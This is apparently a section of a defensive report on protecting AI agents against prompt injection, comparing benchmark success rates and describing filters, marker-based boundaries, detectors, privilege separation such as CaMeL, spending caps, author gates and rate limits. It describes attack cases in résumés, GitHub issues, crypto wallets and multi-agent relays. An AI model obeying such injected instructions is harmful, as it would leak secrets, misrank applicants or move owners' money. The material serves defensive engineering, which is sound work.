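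OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that another model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13% against indirect injection, or about one failure in 35 cases. That percentage alone doesn't show how many attempts an attacker had or whether the attacker could adapt.

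*FrontierBreach*, an outside test by the security company PromptArmor, includes Google's newest models. It places attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and allows five attempts per case. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. They succeeded 33.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is an improvement.

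Google's models lead PromptArmor's test, whereas Anthropic's lead Gray Swan's. The tests covered different model versions, but both included Claude Opus 5, which did worse with five attempts in PromptArmor's test (10.0%) than with 15 in Gray Swan's (4.8%). The gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra is within the margin of error, but the one between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is not. An operator might choose a different model depending on which ranking they saw.

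### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test leaves out attackers who study the defence and then write an attack to get past it, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Opus 5's results show how much a score can depend on the choice of attacks. In July 2026, the attack success rate against it after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun leaving its safety classifiers on during the test but found that this did not weaken resistance, so the new attacks probably explain most of the increase.

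In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that average includes clumsy first drafts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower, presumably because some scenarios resisted nearly every attack.

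More recent tests let attackers adapt, and the results vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In June, adaptive attackers had 200 attempts at each coding scenario. Their success rate was 0.41% against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts would still be 56%.

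In July, Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). These are large improvements, and some held up against attackers who adapted. But the attack on auto mode that Rehberger reported also targeted Opus 5.

Most tests also cover only a single session. In a survey of research up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as the false memories that Zhang and colleagues planted in OpenClaw.

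### Removing text that people cannot see

The simplest filter deletes any text a person would not see on the page. It doesn't interpret the text, so it removes hidden lists of skills as well as hidden commands. This is useful for résumés, where commands are a small minority of the hidden text. The filter does little harm to honest writers, apart from the GitHub projects that use hidden text to signal to their own agents.

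*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this filter and several others on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an instruction to the screener, delivered by one of nine techniques. Without a defence, all 72 instructions worked. When the software kept only the text that a browser would display, 24 (33.3%) still worked. The same number of résumés used the three techniques this filter can't stop: plain visible text, invisible characters inserted into words, and lookalike letters from other alphabets.

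Barach then added two more filters, one to clean up the unusual characters and one to delete familiar phrases addressed to the evaluator. Twelve of the instructions (16.7%) still worked, because an applicant could reword an instruction to avoid those phrases.

### Marking outside text

Another approach leaves the stranger's text in place but marks where it begins and ends. ResumeShield puts the résumé between two markers and tells the model never to follow instructions between them. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't fake the end of the section and make the text that follows look like the operator's.

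In Barach's test, the markers reduced the attack success rate to zero even without the other filters. But the rate was zero because the screener was a simple program, not a language model, and one of its rules was to ignore instructions between the markers. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partly, and says that testing real models is the most important next step.

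The competition is better evidence of how real models behave, and fake boundaries were among the attacks that transferred best in it. Deleting exact copies of the markers helps, but an attacker can write something similar instead. Marking outside text is still worth doing because it adds only about 55 tokens to each prompt. Marking can't protect against a false qualification, because the model is supposed to consider the applicant's qualifications.

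### A second model as detector

A detector reads the incoming text and flags anything that looks like an attack. It can be another language model, a smaller classifier or a set of rules. Barach's detector used rules and caught 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés. The four it missed all contained reworded instructions in visible text.

Barach calls this a "concealment dilemma". Hidden text is suspicious whatever it contains, while a visible instruction might embarrass the applicant if a recruiter reads it. The dilemma is weaker for someone attacking a triage bot, because the bot may act before anyone reads the issue.

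In many of Anthropic's products, a detector inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding agent's auto mode, a classifier also blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But an attacker who can practise against the whole system will choose text that gets past both, so the actual share could be much higher.

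In tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the success rate of 200 attempts on a graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a useful reduction, but most of the attacks that worked without safeguards still worked with them. A language model used as a detector is also vulnerable, because the text it checks can contain instructions for the detector.

### How many alarms would be false

A detector can make few mistakes and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a share *r* of items are attacks, and the detector flags a share *d* of the attacks and a share *f* of the harmless items. The share of flags that are correct is

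*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. A detector that flags 0.1% of harmless items would flag about 3,300 of them for every real attack, even if it caught every one. If it scanned all of the roughly 780,000 new issues and pull requests each day, it would raise about 780 false alarms daily and find a real attack roughly every four days.

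A single project that receives 20 new items a day would get a false alarm about every 50 days, which is easy to check. But at the average rate, it would wait about 450 years for a real attack of this kind. Its maintainers would come to expect every alarm to be false, and might dismiss a real one.

A targeted project faces a higher rate of attacks. Google's Gemini CLI project received at least one hidden attack per 7,200 items, so the same detector would raise about seven false alarms for each real attack. With so few false alarms, maintainers could reasonably check every flag.

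Manipulation attempts are more common in résumés, but a mistake there affects a job applicant. Suppose 1% of 10,000 résumés contain hidden manipulation, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Number of résumés | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 189 |

The flags are correct 48% of the time, so an employer who automatically rejected every flagged résumé would turn away more honest applicants than manipulators. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, and points out that unusual formatting can come from an applicant's software or template.

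The result also depends on what the detector looks for. Only about seven résumés in 10,000 contain an explicit hidden instruction, so if a detector with the same error rates looked only for instructions, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

Barach's detector raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 32 clean résumés. At 95% confidence, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, which would mean flagging roughly 890 of every 10,000 honest applicants. Removing hidden text and marking outside text avoid this problem because the software treats every submission the same way, without flagging anyone.

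### What a lower success rate is worth

An optimist would say that a defence can be imperfect as long as it makes attacks too much trouble. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. That is about 12 attempts at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition and 200 at Opus 4.5's. Two hundred hostile issues from one account would be hard to miss. Skill matters too, since the 50 most active participants in the competition made about 88% of the successful attacks. The average stranger who copies an old attack will probably fail against a recent model.

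A pessimist would reply that the most dangerous strangers are more skilled than average and can make their failed attempts on a private copy of the bot. Practising on a weaker model doesn't help much against the most resistant models, so those models make practice more expensive, but they don't prevent it.

The evidence supports both views, and which one matters more depends on what the agent controls. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each private attempt costs ten cents, finding a text that works costs about $100 on average. Few people would spend that to put the wrong label on a bug report, but the tokens in Grok's wallet were worth at least $155,000.

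## Limiting what the triggered agent can do

An operator who can't prevent every injection can still limit what a successful one achieves, by designing the software around the model on the assumption that strangers will sometimes steer it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a strict standard in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

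The main technique is privilege separation, which programmers used in operating systems long before language models. It splits a program into one part that deals with outsiders and has few powers, and another that holds the remaining powers and accepts only narrow requests from the first.

### Rebuilding the triage bot

The broad triage bot can run shell commands and change the project's code. An attack on it usually takes four steps. First, the attacker's text steers the model. Second, the model uses a tool to read a secret or run the attacker's code. Third, the agent sends the secret out or leaves altered files where a more powerful job will load them. Fourth, the attacker uses what they have gained. The rebuilt bot blocks the second and third steps but not the first.

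A short program with no model in it starts each run. It fetches only the issue that triggered the run and passes its title and body to a model. A hostile issue can therefore affect only its own label, whereas with GitHub Next's bot it might affect the labels of other issues.

The model that reads the issue has no tools or credentials, which blocks the second step. Khan's attack on Cline's bot would have failed against this setup because the model could not have installed a package. Keeping secrets out of this stage is safer than hiding them within it, because developers can overlook a way for the model to reach them, as Microsoft found with Anthropic's file-reading tool.

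The model has to answer with one of the seven labels. A second program checks the answer against the list and leaves the issue unlabelled unless the answer exactly matches one of them. This blocks the third step, because a label can reveal very little. Counting the option of no label, there are eight possible outcomes, so one run can reveal at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits. If such a key reached the model by mistake, an attacker would need at least 80 runs to extract it, whereas a free-text comment could reveal it in one.

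The second program then applies the label. It takes the issue number from GitHub's event, not from the model, because otherwise a stranger could get the model to relabel someone else's issue. The program's credential covers only issues, but GitHub's *Security Architecture* shows that the permission to label issues also allows commenting on them and opening new ones. The program itself therefore has to be limited to adding labels.

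An operator may also want the model to search the project's code, for example to check whether a reported bug exists. This requires giving the model tools again, so three more limits become important.

First, the bot's job should not share a build cache with a job that holds more powerful credentials. This would have closed the route from Cline's bot to its release job. The simplest solution is for the release job not to use the shared cache, as Cline's maintainers eventually decided.

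The bot's machine should also be able to connect only to the addresses it needs. This prevents the agent from sending data to an attacker's server or downloading code from it. But a GitHub bot will normally need access to GitHub, where Khan had put his package and Guan's attacks published stolen keys. A network limit alone would probably not have stopped these attacks.

Finally, each run should start without notes from earlier runs, so a false claim in one issue can't influence later decisions the way the planted posts influenced OpenClaw agents. The drawback is that the bot can't learn from maintainers' corrections.

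After all these changes, a stranger can still trick the bot into applying the wrong label. The checking program can't detect this, because the wrong label is also on the list of allowed labels. The harm depends on what the label does. If the bot labels a report of a security flaw as a question, maintainers may read it late. If a label starts a coding agent, a stranger can trigger that agent, so the operator should keep such labels off the list.

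### GitHub's version of the design

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system behind GitHub Next's bot, already works in much the same way. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in an isolated container without secrets. Separate programs hold the model key and the GitHub credential and forward the agent's requests. A firewall limits which sites the agent can reach.

The agent can read the project but can't write to it. To post a comment, it records a request. After the agent finishes, ordinary programs check whether the operator allowed that kind of action, moderate the text and remove any secrets. A separate job with write permission then carries out the approved requests.

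According to GitHub's current *Safe Outputs* documentation, an agent's default limits for one run are one comment, one new issue, one proposed pull request and five requests to add labels. These limits hold even if a stranger completely controls the model, because the model plays no part in enforcing them.

GitHub also runs a second AI model to look for leaked secrets and malicious code before anything is published. This check is less dependable than the limits because, by default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one might also mislead the other.

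Operators can let an agent keep notes between runs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) separates these notes into four levels of trust, so that a run restricted to approved material doesn't load notes from a run that read a stranger's post. This is a middle option between starting every run with a fresh memory and sharing one memory across all runs.

The specification also acknowledges that a steered agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits. In GitLost, one comment was enough to do serious harm because the operator had let the agent read a private project. Removing secrets from the comment would not have helped much, since software can recognise a credential by its format but cannot identify which ordinary sentences are confidential. An operator therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what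 it can write.

All of this is GitHub's description of its own design, not a test of how well it resists attack.

### Six patterns for other agents

The rebuilt triage bot is simple because its steps are always the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that also cover less predictable work.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action chosen, if a stranger writes the request |
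| Plan, then execute | The model decides on its actions before reading any outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and another component combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own item |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and a second reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
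| Code, then execute | The model first writes a program, which then calls the tools and passes outside text to models without tools | Change the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request after turning it into a query, before a model writes the reply | Influence the query |

The rebuilt triage bot is a small version of map-reduce, with a separate run for each issue.

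A résumé screener can use the same pattern. If one model reads all the résumés together, an applicant can include an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose having a separate model score each résumé and an ordinary program rank the scores. An applicant's text then can't change how the model reads a competitor's résumé.

An instruction hidden in a résumé can still inflate the applicant's own score, which pushes competitors down the ranking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an applicant could also do this by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. Having the model extract facts, such as years of experience, instead of giving a score partly addresses the problem. The applicant can still lie, but a recruiter can compare each fact with the résumé.

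Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten worked examples, not experiments. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they advise developers to build agents for specific tasks.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. It tries to protect agents that handle many kinds of request. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their manager. Before anything reads the calendar, a privileged model writes a short program that fetches the schedule, has a second model format it, and sends the result to the manager's address. The second model reads the calendar but has no tools.

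Special software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Hostile text in a calendar entry can change what the email contains, but it can't make the program send a second one. The operator can also set rules about where data may go, such as a ban on emailing private data to anyone without permission to see it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against an attacking model that rewrote its text over six rounds, using only feedback on whether each version had worked. One filter, PIGuard, had blocked every attack from a fixed set on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks got past it. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, with at most about 2% of attacks succeeding against any of the five models it protected. Rewording an attack helps less against CaMeL because the software doesn't need to recognise the attack.

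CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of its tasks without a defence and 40.4% with CaMeL. Only about 2% of the rewritten attacks had worked on the undefended Haiku, so in that test an operator would have given up about 30 percentage points of task completion to remove a small risk. That could still be worthwhile if the agent controls a wallet and strangers can attack it hundreds of times.

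CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested it on 112 tasks in which several agents work together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data, which is probably easier for models that program better. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters and warnings in the prompt.

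Some designs lower scores less. ROPE, which checks where the details of each sensitive action came from, lowered them by at most 7 points in the main *AutoDojo* tests, although more attacks succeeded on some models. Several researchers helped develop both ROPE and *AutoDojo*, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Having one agent read the untrusted text and another hold the tools may provide most of the protection. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a test with 649 attacks that had all worked on a single agent. Two (0.31%) still worked after the developers split the agent this way, 92 (14.18%) worked when they only put the messages into a fixed format, and none worked when they did both. However, the attacks were chosen because they had succeeded against the original agent, and nobody adapted them to the new design.

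These costs apply mainly to assistants that have to plan a new task each time. A triage bot does the same task in every run, so a programmer can write its steps once and test them. The rebuilt bot has much of CaMeL's protection without a model having to write a program.

### When one agent passes text to another

Protecting each agent separately does not always protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the records from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the records to an outside address.

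The first two agents correctly treated the hidden instruction as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The hidden instruction therefore reached that agent's privileged model, which added the email to its program.

The researchers split each request into an instruction and a set of data. The software rejects any instruction that contains content from a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. In a larger test with 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the split requests. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but the attacks did not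 adapt to it.

The same problem can arise when a triage bot writes a summary for a coding agent. A fixed label or a file number is much safer to pass on than a paragraph that might contain the stranger's instructions. Operators also need to check which actions start other agents. GitHub's permitted outputs include assigning an issue to its Copilot coding agent, starting other workflows and, as an experimental feature, merging code, all of which let a manipulated agent do things its own permissions don't allow.

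### Spending caps and recipient lists

Agents that control money need the same separation. The model can propose a payment, but ordinary software should decide whether to make it. CryptoSlate recommends that this software check each payment's recipient, currency, amount and timing, and stop any payment that breaks the owner's rules.

A list of approved recipients would have stopped the payment from Grok's wallet, because the attacker's address would not have been on it. Such a list suits an agent that pays regular suppliers, but not one that sends tips or prizes to new people. For refunds, the software can take the recipient and the maximum amount from the original order, so the model never supplies either.

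A spending cap limits the loss from theft to the cap for each period multiplied by the number of periods before someone intervenes. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the attacker could have taken at most $1,000 from Grok's wallet on the first day, instead of at least $155,000. If nobody noticed for ten days, the loss could reach $10,000. The cap has to apply to the wallet's total spending rather than to each payment, since an attacker could otherwise split a large payment into many small ones.

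A low cap may also remove an attacker's motive. In the earlier example, finding a text that works costs the attacker about $100. Stealing $50 would not cover that cost unless the same text also works on other wallets or the attacker can return each day.

CryptoSlate also recommends separate read and write modes. In read mode, the agent can follow prices and suggest trades but can't move money. Write mode requires the owner's confirmation, a limit on the size of each order, and an approved recipient or exchange. The order limit matters even if the agent can't send money to strangers, because an attacker who owns a nearly worthless token could persuade the agent to buy it at a high price.

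These limits work only if they are turned on and an outsider can't change them. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and recipient lists. But optional controls were of little use for Grok's wallet, which nobody at xAI administered. A low cap on every new wallet would have been better. CryptoSlate also suggests a separate review before a wallet gains new powers, such as those the membership pass reportedly gave Grok's wallet.

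### When the job needs the powers

Some jobs need the capabilities this approach removes. An agent that fixes reported bugs has to understand the report, edit code and run tests. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, the agent sees outside code and documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to about 30 characters. It would therefore miss the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

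*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests a less restrictive design. One agent reads the bug report and passes on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. These give the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the files and lines that look suspicious. The design also limits the length of any list the agent passes on, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message.

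A second agent, which never sees the report, writes three plans for the repair. A model that has seen the report chooses one by number, and a third agent then writes the repair from the chosen plan and the list of suspicious lines. When Jacob and colleagues tested the design on 180 real bug reports, to which they had added an instruction to create an unrelated file, the attack success rate fell to zero.

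The design was not meant to stop reports that are merely misleading. A stranger could describe a working security check as a bug, and the first agent might then direct the others to the lines that contain it, using only permitted numbers and categories. The agent that writes the repair also never sees the reporter's error message or description of the problem, which could make an honest report harder to act on.

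Operators can reasonably object that too many restrictions remove the benefit of having an agent. According to GitHub's specification, banning all changes would reduce agents to advisers, and requiring manual approval creates bottlenecks. *Under the hood* describes a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility" in keeping secrets from coding agents, which need compilers and many other programs from the machine they run on. GitHub compromises by letting the agent use those programs while hiding selected files and blocking most changes to the machine.

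Ma and colleagues' results support this objection for open-ended work. Without a defence, GPT-4o mini completed 46.7% of tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. It completed only 6.7% with Progent, which restricts the agent's tools according to the user's request, but 43.3% with ROPE, so the loss depends heavily on how a defence restricts the agent.

The objection is much weaker for triage, because the rebuilt bot still labels every issue and loses only its free-text comments. The operator can replace some of those comments with prewritten replies, such as a request for the program's version number, and let the model choose which to post.

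## Restricting who can start the agent and how often

Some agents need dangerous powers to do their job, but their operators can still keep most strangers away from those agents. An author gate lets only certain accounts start an agent or have it read their text. A rate limit caps the runs, actions or spending that one account, or all accounts together, can cause in a given period. Neither measure depends on the model recognising an attack.

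### Author gates in use

On GitHub, starting an agent usually requires write access, which is permission to change a project's code. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, only people with write access can start the company's agent by default, though an operator can list other trusted users and bots. Anthropic's *Security* guidance describes the same default for its action, which also ignores bots unless the operator allows them.

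An operator can weaken these gates in any workflow file. In June, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of rules that a workflow file can't override. An organisation's administrators can decide which people, roles and apps may trigger workflows in all its projects, and GitHub checks this before each run. Administrators can first try a mode that only records what the rules would have blocked.

A looser rule restricts only people who haven't contributed before. GitHub (2021) announced that a maintainer would have to approve workflow runs on a first-time contributor's pull request. The approval covers only the current version of the code, so the contributor can't get harmless code approved and then swap in something else. Guideflow's *How to require approval for fork pull request workflows from first-time contributors* shows a narrower option that applies only to people who are also new to GitHub.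 GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* describes this approval as a step for pull requests, so it doesn't protect a triage bot that runs on new issues.

With vouching, existing members decide whom to trust. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto released the software *Vouch* in February 2026 to deal with what Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, calls a "deluge of worthless AI-generated PRs". A trusted member vouches for or denounces someone in a comment, and Vouch adds that person to a public list. When someone opens a pull request, Vouch checks the list and can close the request if nobody has vouched for the author. A later version can also check people who open issues.

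Hashimoto calls the system experimental and designed it to keep out poor contributions, not prompt injection. An operator who uses it to protect an agent has to make the agent wait for the result of the check. Otherwise the same pull request could start both the check and the agent, and the agent might read the text before the software closes the request.

Projects can also use each other's lists, which saves newcomers from proving themselves repeatedly but lets one project's mistake spread to the others. Patient attackers can also earn trust. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, a contributor spent about two years gaining a maintainer's confidence before adding a backdoor.

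### Whose text the agent reads

Limiting who can start an agent doesn't limit whose text it reads. A workflow from OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, starts a Claude review only when an owner, member or collaborator comments "/claude" on a pull request. The agent then reads that pull request, which a stranger may have written. OpenAI's *Security* page describes a similar case, in which a trusted user starts a run by adding a label to a stranger's issue.

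This arrangement still helps, because a stranger can no longer choose when the agent runs or start it repeatedly. A maintainer can also read the text before starting the agent, but won't see instructions in an HTML comment unless they open the raw version.

A separate gate can control what the agent reads. Anthropic lets operators of public projects list the users whose comments Claude receives. GitHub's Agentic Workflows system has a more detailed filter with four main levels of trust. The operator sets a minimum level, and the filter removes anything below that level before it reaches the model.

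| Level | Whose text qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Anyone's, once a maintainer has accepted it into the main code |
| Approved | Owners, members, collaborators and listed trusted users |
| Unapproved | Past contributors, and people making their first contribution to this project |
| None | Everyone else, including people who have never contributed code on GitHub |

Public projects default to the "approved" level. A maintainer can raise a stranger's issue to that level by adding a designated label, or lower an item's level by adding a refusal label, which takes priority. An operator can also block particular users completely.

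An approval label stays on an issue even if the issue's text changes. If the author can edit the issue after a maintainer has approved it, the agent may read something the maintainer never saw. Operators should therefore tie approval to a fixed version, as GitHub does for first-time contributors' code. Comments can cause a similar problem. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports that someone barred from starting Anthropic's agent could still get text into an authorised run.

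The account that posts a text may also not belong to the person who wrote it. In the Discord attack that Nakibly and Babo found, a game bot turned a user's request into a GitHub issue. A check on the GitHub account alone would have covered the bot, not the user.

### How gates fail

The simplest failure is a setting that lets anyone start the agent, which Cline's maintainers used for their triage bot. Anthropic's guidance labels this setting "RISKY" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as issue labelling. But the example triage workflow that Isbarov and colleagues took from Anthropic let anyone start the agent and did not restrict its tools, so an operator who copied it would have needed to add that restriction.

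Checks can also be too lenient with bots. Operators often want automated accounts to start an agent, so the software may treat those accounts differently from people's. But anyone can register an app on GitHub, and the app's account then counts as a bot, so the bot label doesn't show whether the project trusts whoever controls the account.

GMO Flatt Security found a flaw of this kind in Claude Code Action. The firm's researcher RyotaK reported it to Anthropic in January 2026, and Anthropic fixed the main problem within four days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's own action project used the vulnerable workflow, so one GitHub issue opened there could have put malicious code in the action and then in projects that install it. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that attackers had already exploited variants of the related misconfigurations before the details were published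 in June.

Listing each trusted bot by name is safer. OpenAI's action has a list for this that doesn't accept a wildcard. It also has a broader setting, off by default, that lets bots bypass the write-access check. Vouch lets bots through automatically, so an operator who uses it to protect an agent should check bots separately.

A gate is also weak if outsiders can grant themselves the privilege it checks. According to CryptoSlate, a membership pass in Grok's wallet reportedly widened the wallet's powers before the attack. A stranger who can send a wallet such a pass can widen its powers too. A triage bot on GitHub could create the same problem if it is allowed to apply the label that marks text as approved for other agents, because a stranger could get the bot to apply that label to their own issue. GitHub's optional feature for approving text with a thumbs-up avoids this because, by default,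 it counts only reactions from accounts that are already trusted.

An approval written as ordinary text is even easier to fake. Some projects' agents, for example, leave a hidden note when a change passes review. Nakibly and Babo recommend checking who wrote such a note before acting on it, or replacing it with a label or status that only maintainers can set. They also suggest removing hidden text only when outsiders wrote it, which would preserve the project's own notes.

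### Is a new account a warning sign?

Blocking new accounts requires no list of trusted people, but it would have stopped few of the GitHub attackers. Of their 35 known accounts, only two were less than a month old, and the median age was 2.8 years.

Someone other than the project's owner posted 30 of Nakibly and Babo's 43 attacks. Of those 30, 29 came from accounts with no recorded connection to the target project, so requiring past contributions would have stopped at least those 29. The remaining attack came from an account that no longer exists. Even if that account was new and both of the known new accounts belonged to outsiders, requiring accounts to be at least a month old would have stopped only three of the 30.

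The second gate looks far better, but it would also exclude many honest people, since someone who finds a bug in a program has often never contributed to it. These attackers also had little reason to become contributors, because many of the agents they targeted read issues from anyone. If more projects required a past contribution, an attacker could try to get a small spelling correction accepted first.

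Account age is also a poor reason to suspect an individual. Two of the 35 attacks, about 6%, came from new accounts. If new accounts also write about 6% of honest issues, an account's age gives no information about whether its owner is an attacker. Nakibly and Babo did not measure the ages of honest users' accounts, so there is no way to calculate how useful age is as a signal.

A minimum account age could be more useful against floods of submissions from many accounts, because an attacker would have to create the accounts in advance or obtain old ones. The 43 attacks provide little evidence about this, since most were single posts.

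### What a limit of five runs a day achieves

Suppose an operator lets each account start an agent five times a day. The table shows what an attacker could do with different numbers of accounts, assuming each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success. The cost column uses $1.11 a run, which is what GitInject's billing attack cost when Claude Opus 4.7 gave the very long answer it requested.

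| Attacker's accounts | Runs per day | Chance of at least one success in a day | Possible daily cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5% | $5.55 |
| 10 | 50 | 22% | $55.50 |
| 100 | 500 | 92% | $555 |

A limit of five attempts per account per day works well against an attacker with one account, who would need 100 days to make 500 attempts. An attacker with 100 accounts could make them in one day, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. GitHub accounts are free, but a bank normally checks a customer's identity, so the same limit would be much stronger at Bunq. The limit gives little protection against someone who tests attacks on a private copy of the agent and submits only the one that works.

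GitHub's built-in limit restricts runs over a few hours rather than a full day. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* says an operator can allow each user between one and ten runs in a window of up to three hours. The strictest setting, one run every three hours, still allows about eight a day. The documentation's example allows five an hour, or up to 120 a day. The system checks the limit before starting the agent, so a blocked run doesn't add to the model bill. People with write access are exempt by default, which is convenient for maintainers but means the limit won't slow down someone who steals a maintainer's account.

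An earlier guide, GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows*, presents rate limiting as a way to prevent "a flood of incoming issues" from using up the budget. A per-user limit prevents this only if the flood comes from a few accounts.

### Attacks that only run up the bill

The billing attack in GitInject cost the operator $0.32 even when the model refused the request. At that price, 500 refused requests a day would cost $160.

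The operator could save most of the $1.11 cost of a run by limiting the triage bot to a short answer. At the model's price of $25 per million output tokens, the 32,000-token answer accounts for $0.80 of that cost. A program could also reject very long submissions before the model reads them, though it would turn away some genuine reports with long error logs.

Isbarov and colleagues also describe an attack they chose not to test. Many workflows use a single key for all calls to a model. If strangers repeatedly submit material that breaks the AI company's content rules, the company might suspect the operator and suspend the key. The agent would then stop working for everyone. The researchers rate the risk as low because the submissions would be conspicuous and nobody outside the company knows how many it would take. An operator can limit the damage by using a separate key for each project.

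### How a total cap can shut out honest users

A cap on all users' combined runs or spending is the only rate limit that still bounds the bill when an attacker has unlimited accounts. If the operator allows 50 runs a day in total, the cost in the earlier example can't exceed $55.50.

But the attacker can then use up the allowance. Suppose the project receives 20 legitimate issues a day. Ten accounts that each start five runs just after the allowance renews would use all 50 runs and leave none for those issues. An attacker with 100 accounts could submit 500 issues and wouldn't need careful timing. If these and the 20 legitimate issues arrived in random order, the first 50 would include about two legitimate ones on average (50 × 20/520 ≈ 1.9).

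Queueing the extra submissions doesn't solve this. With 520 arrivals and 50 runs a day, the queue grows by 470 a day until someone removes the hostile issues. GitHub's system can build up a queue even without a daily cap, because by default it runs one agent at a time for each AI engine and lets each run last up to 20 minutes. If every run took the full 20 minutes, the agent could finish only 72 runs a day.

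The operator could reserve 30 of the 50 runs for past contributors and leave 20 for everyone else. Past contributors could then still use the agent during an attack, but newcomers would compete with the attacker for the other 20 runs. This is usually tolerable for a triage bot, since a person can label the issues later. It is a more urgent problem for customers who need a support agent to unlock their accounts.

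Operators need to decide in advance what happens when the allowance runs out. Alerting a person and sending a simple reply that doesn't use a model is better than silence. For a wallet bot, the spending cap should stop payments even if this inconveniences honest users, because the operator can't reverse a theft.

### The cost to newcomers

Author gates tend to exclude the people many of these agents are meant to serve. GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level for community triage but says it excludes first-time interactions, so a typical new user's bug report could go unread. The lowest level lets the agent read everything, and GitHub recommends that a person review the results before the system applies them.

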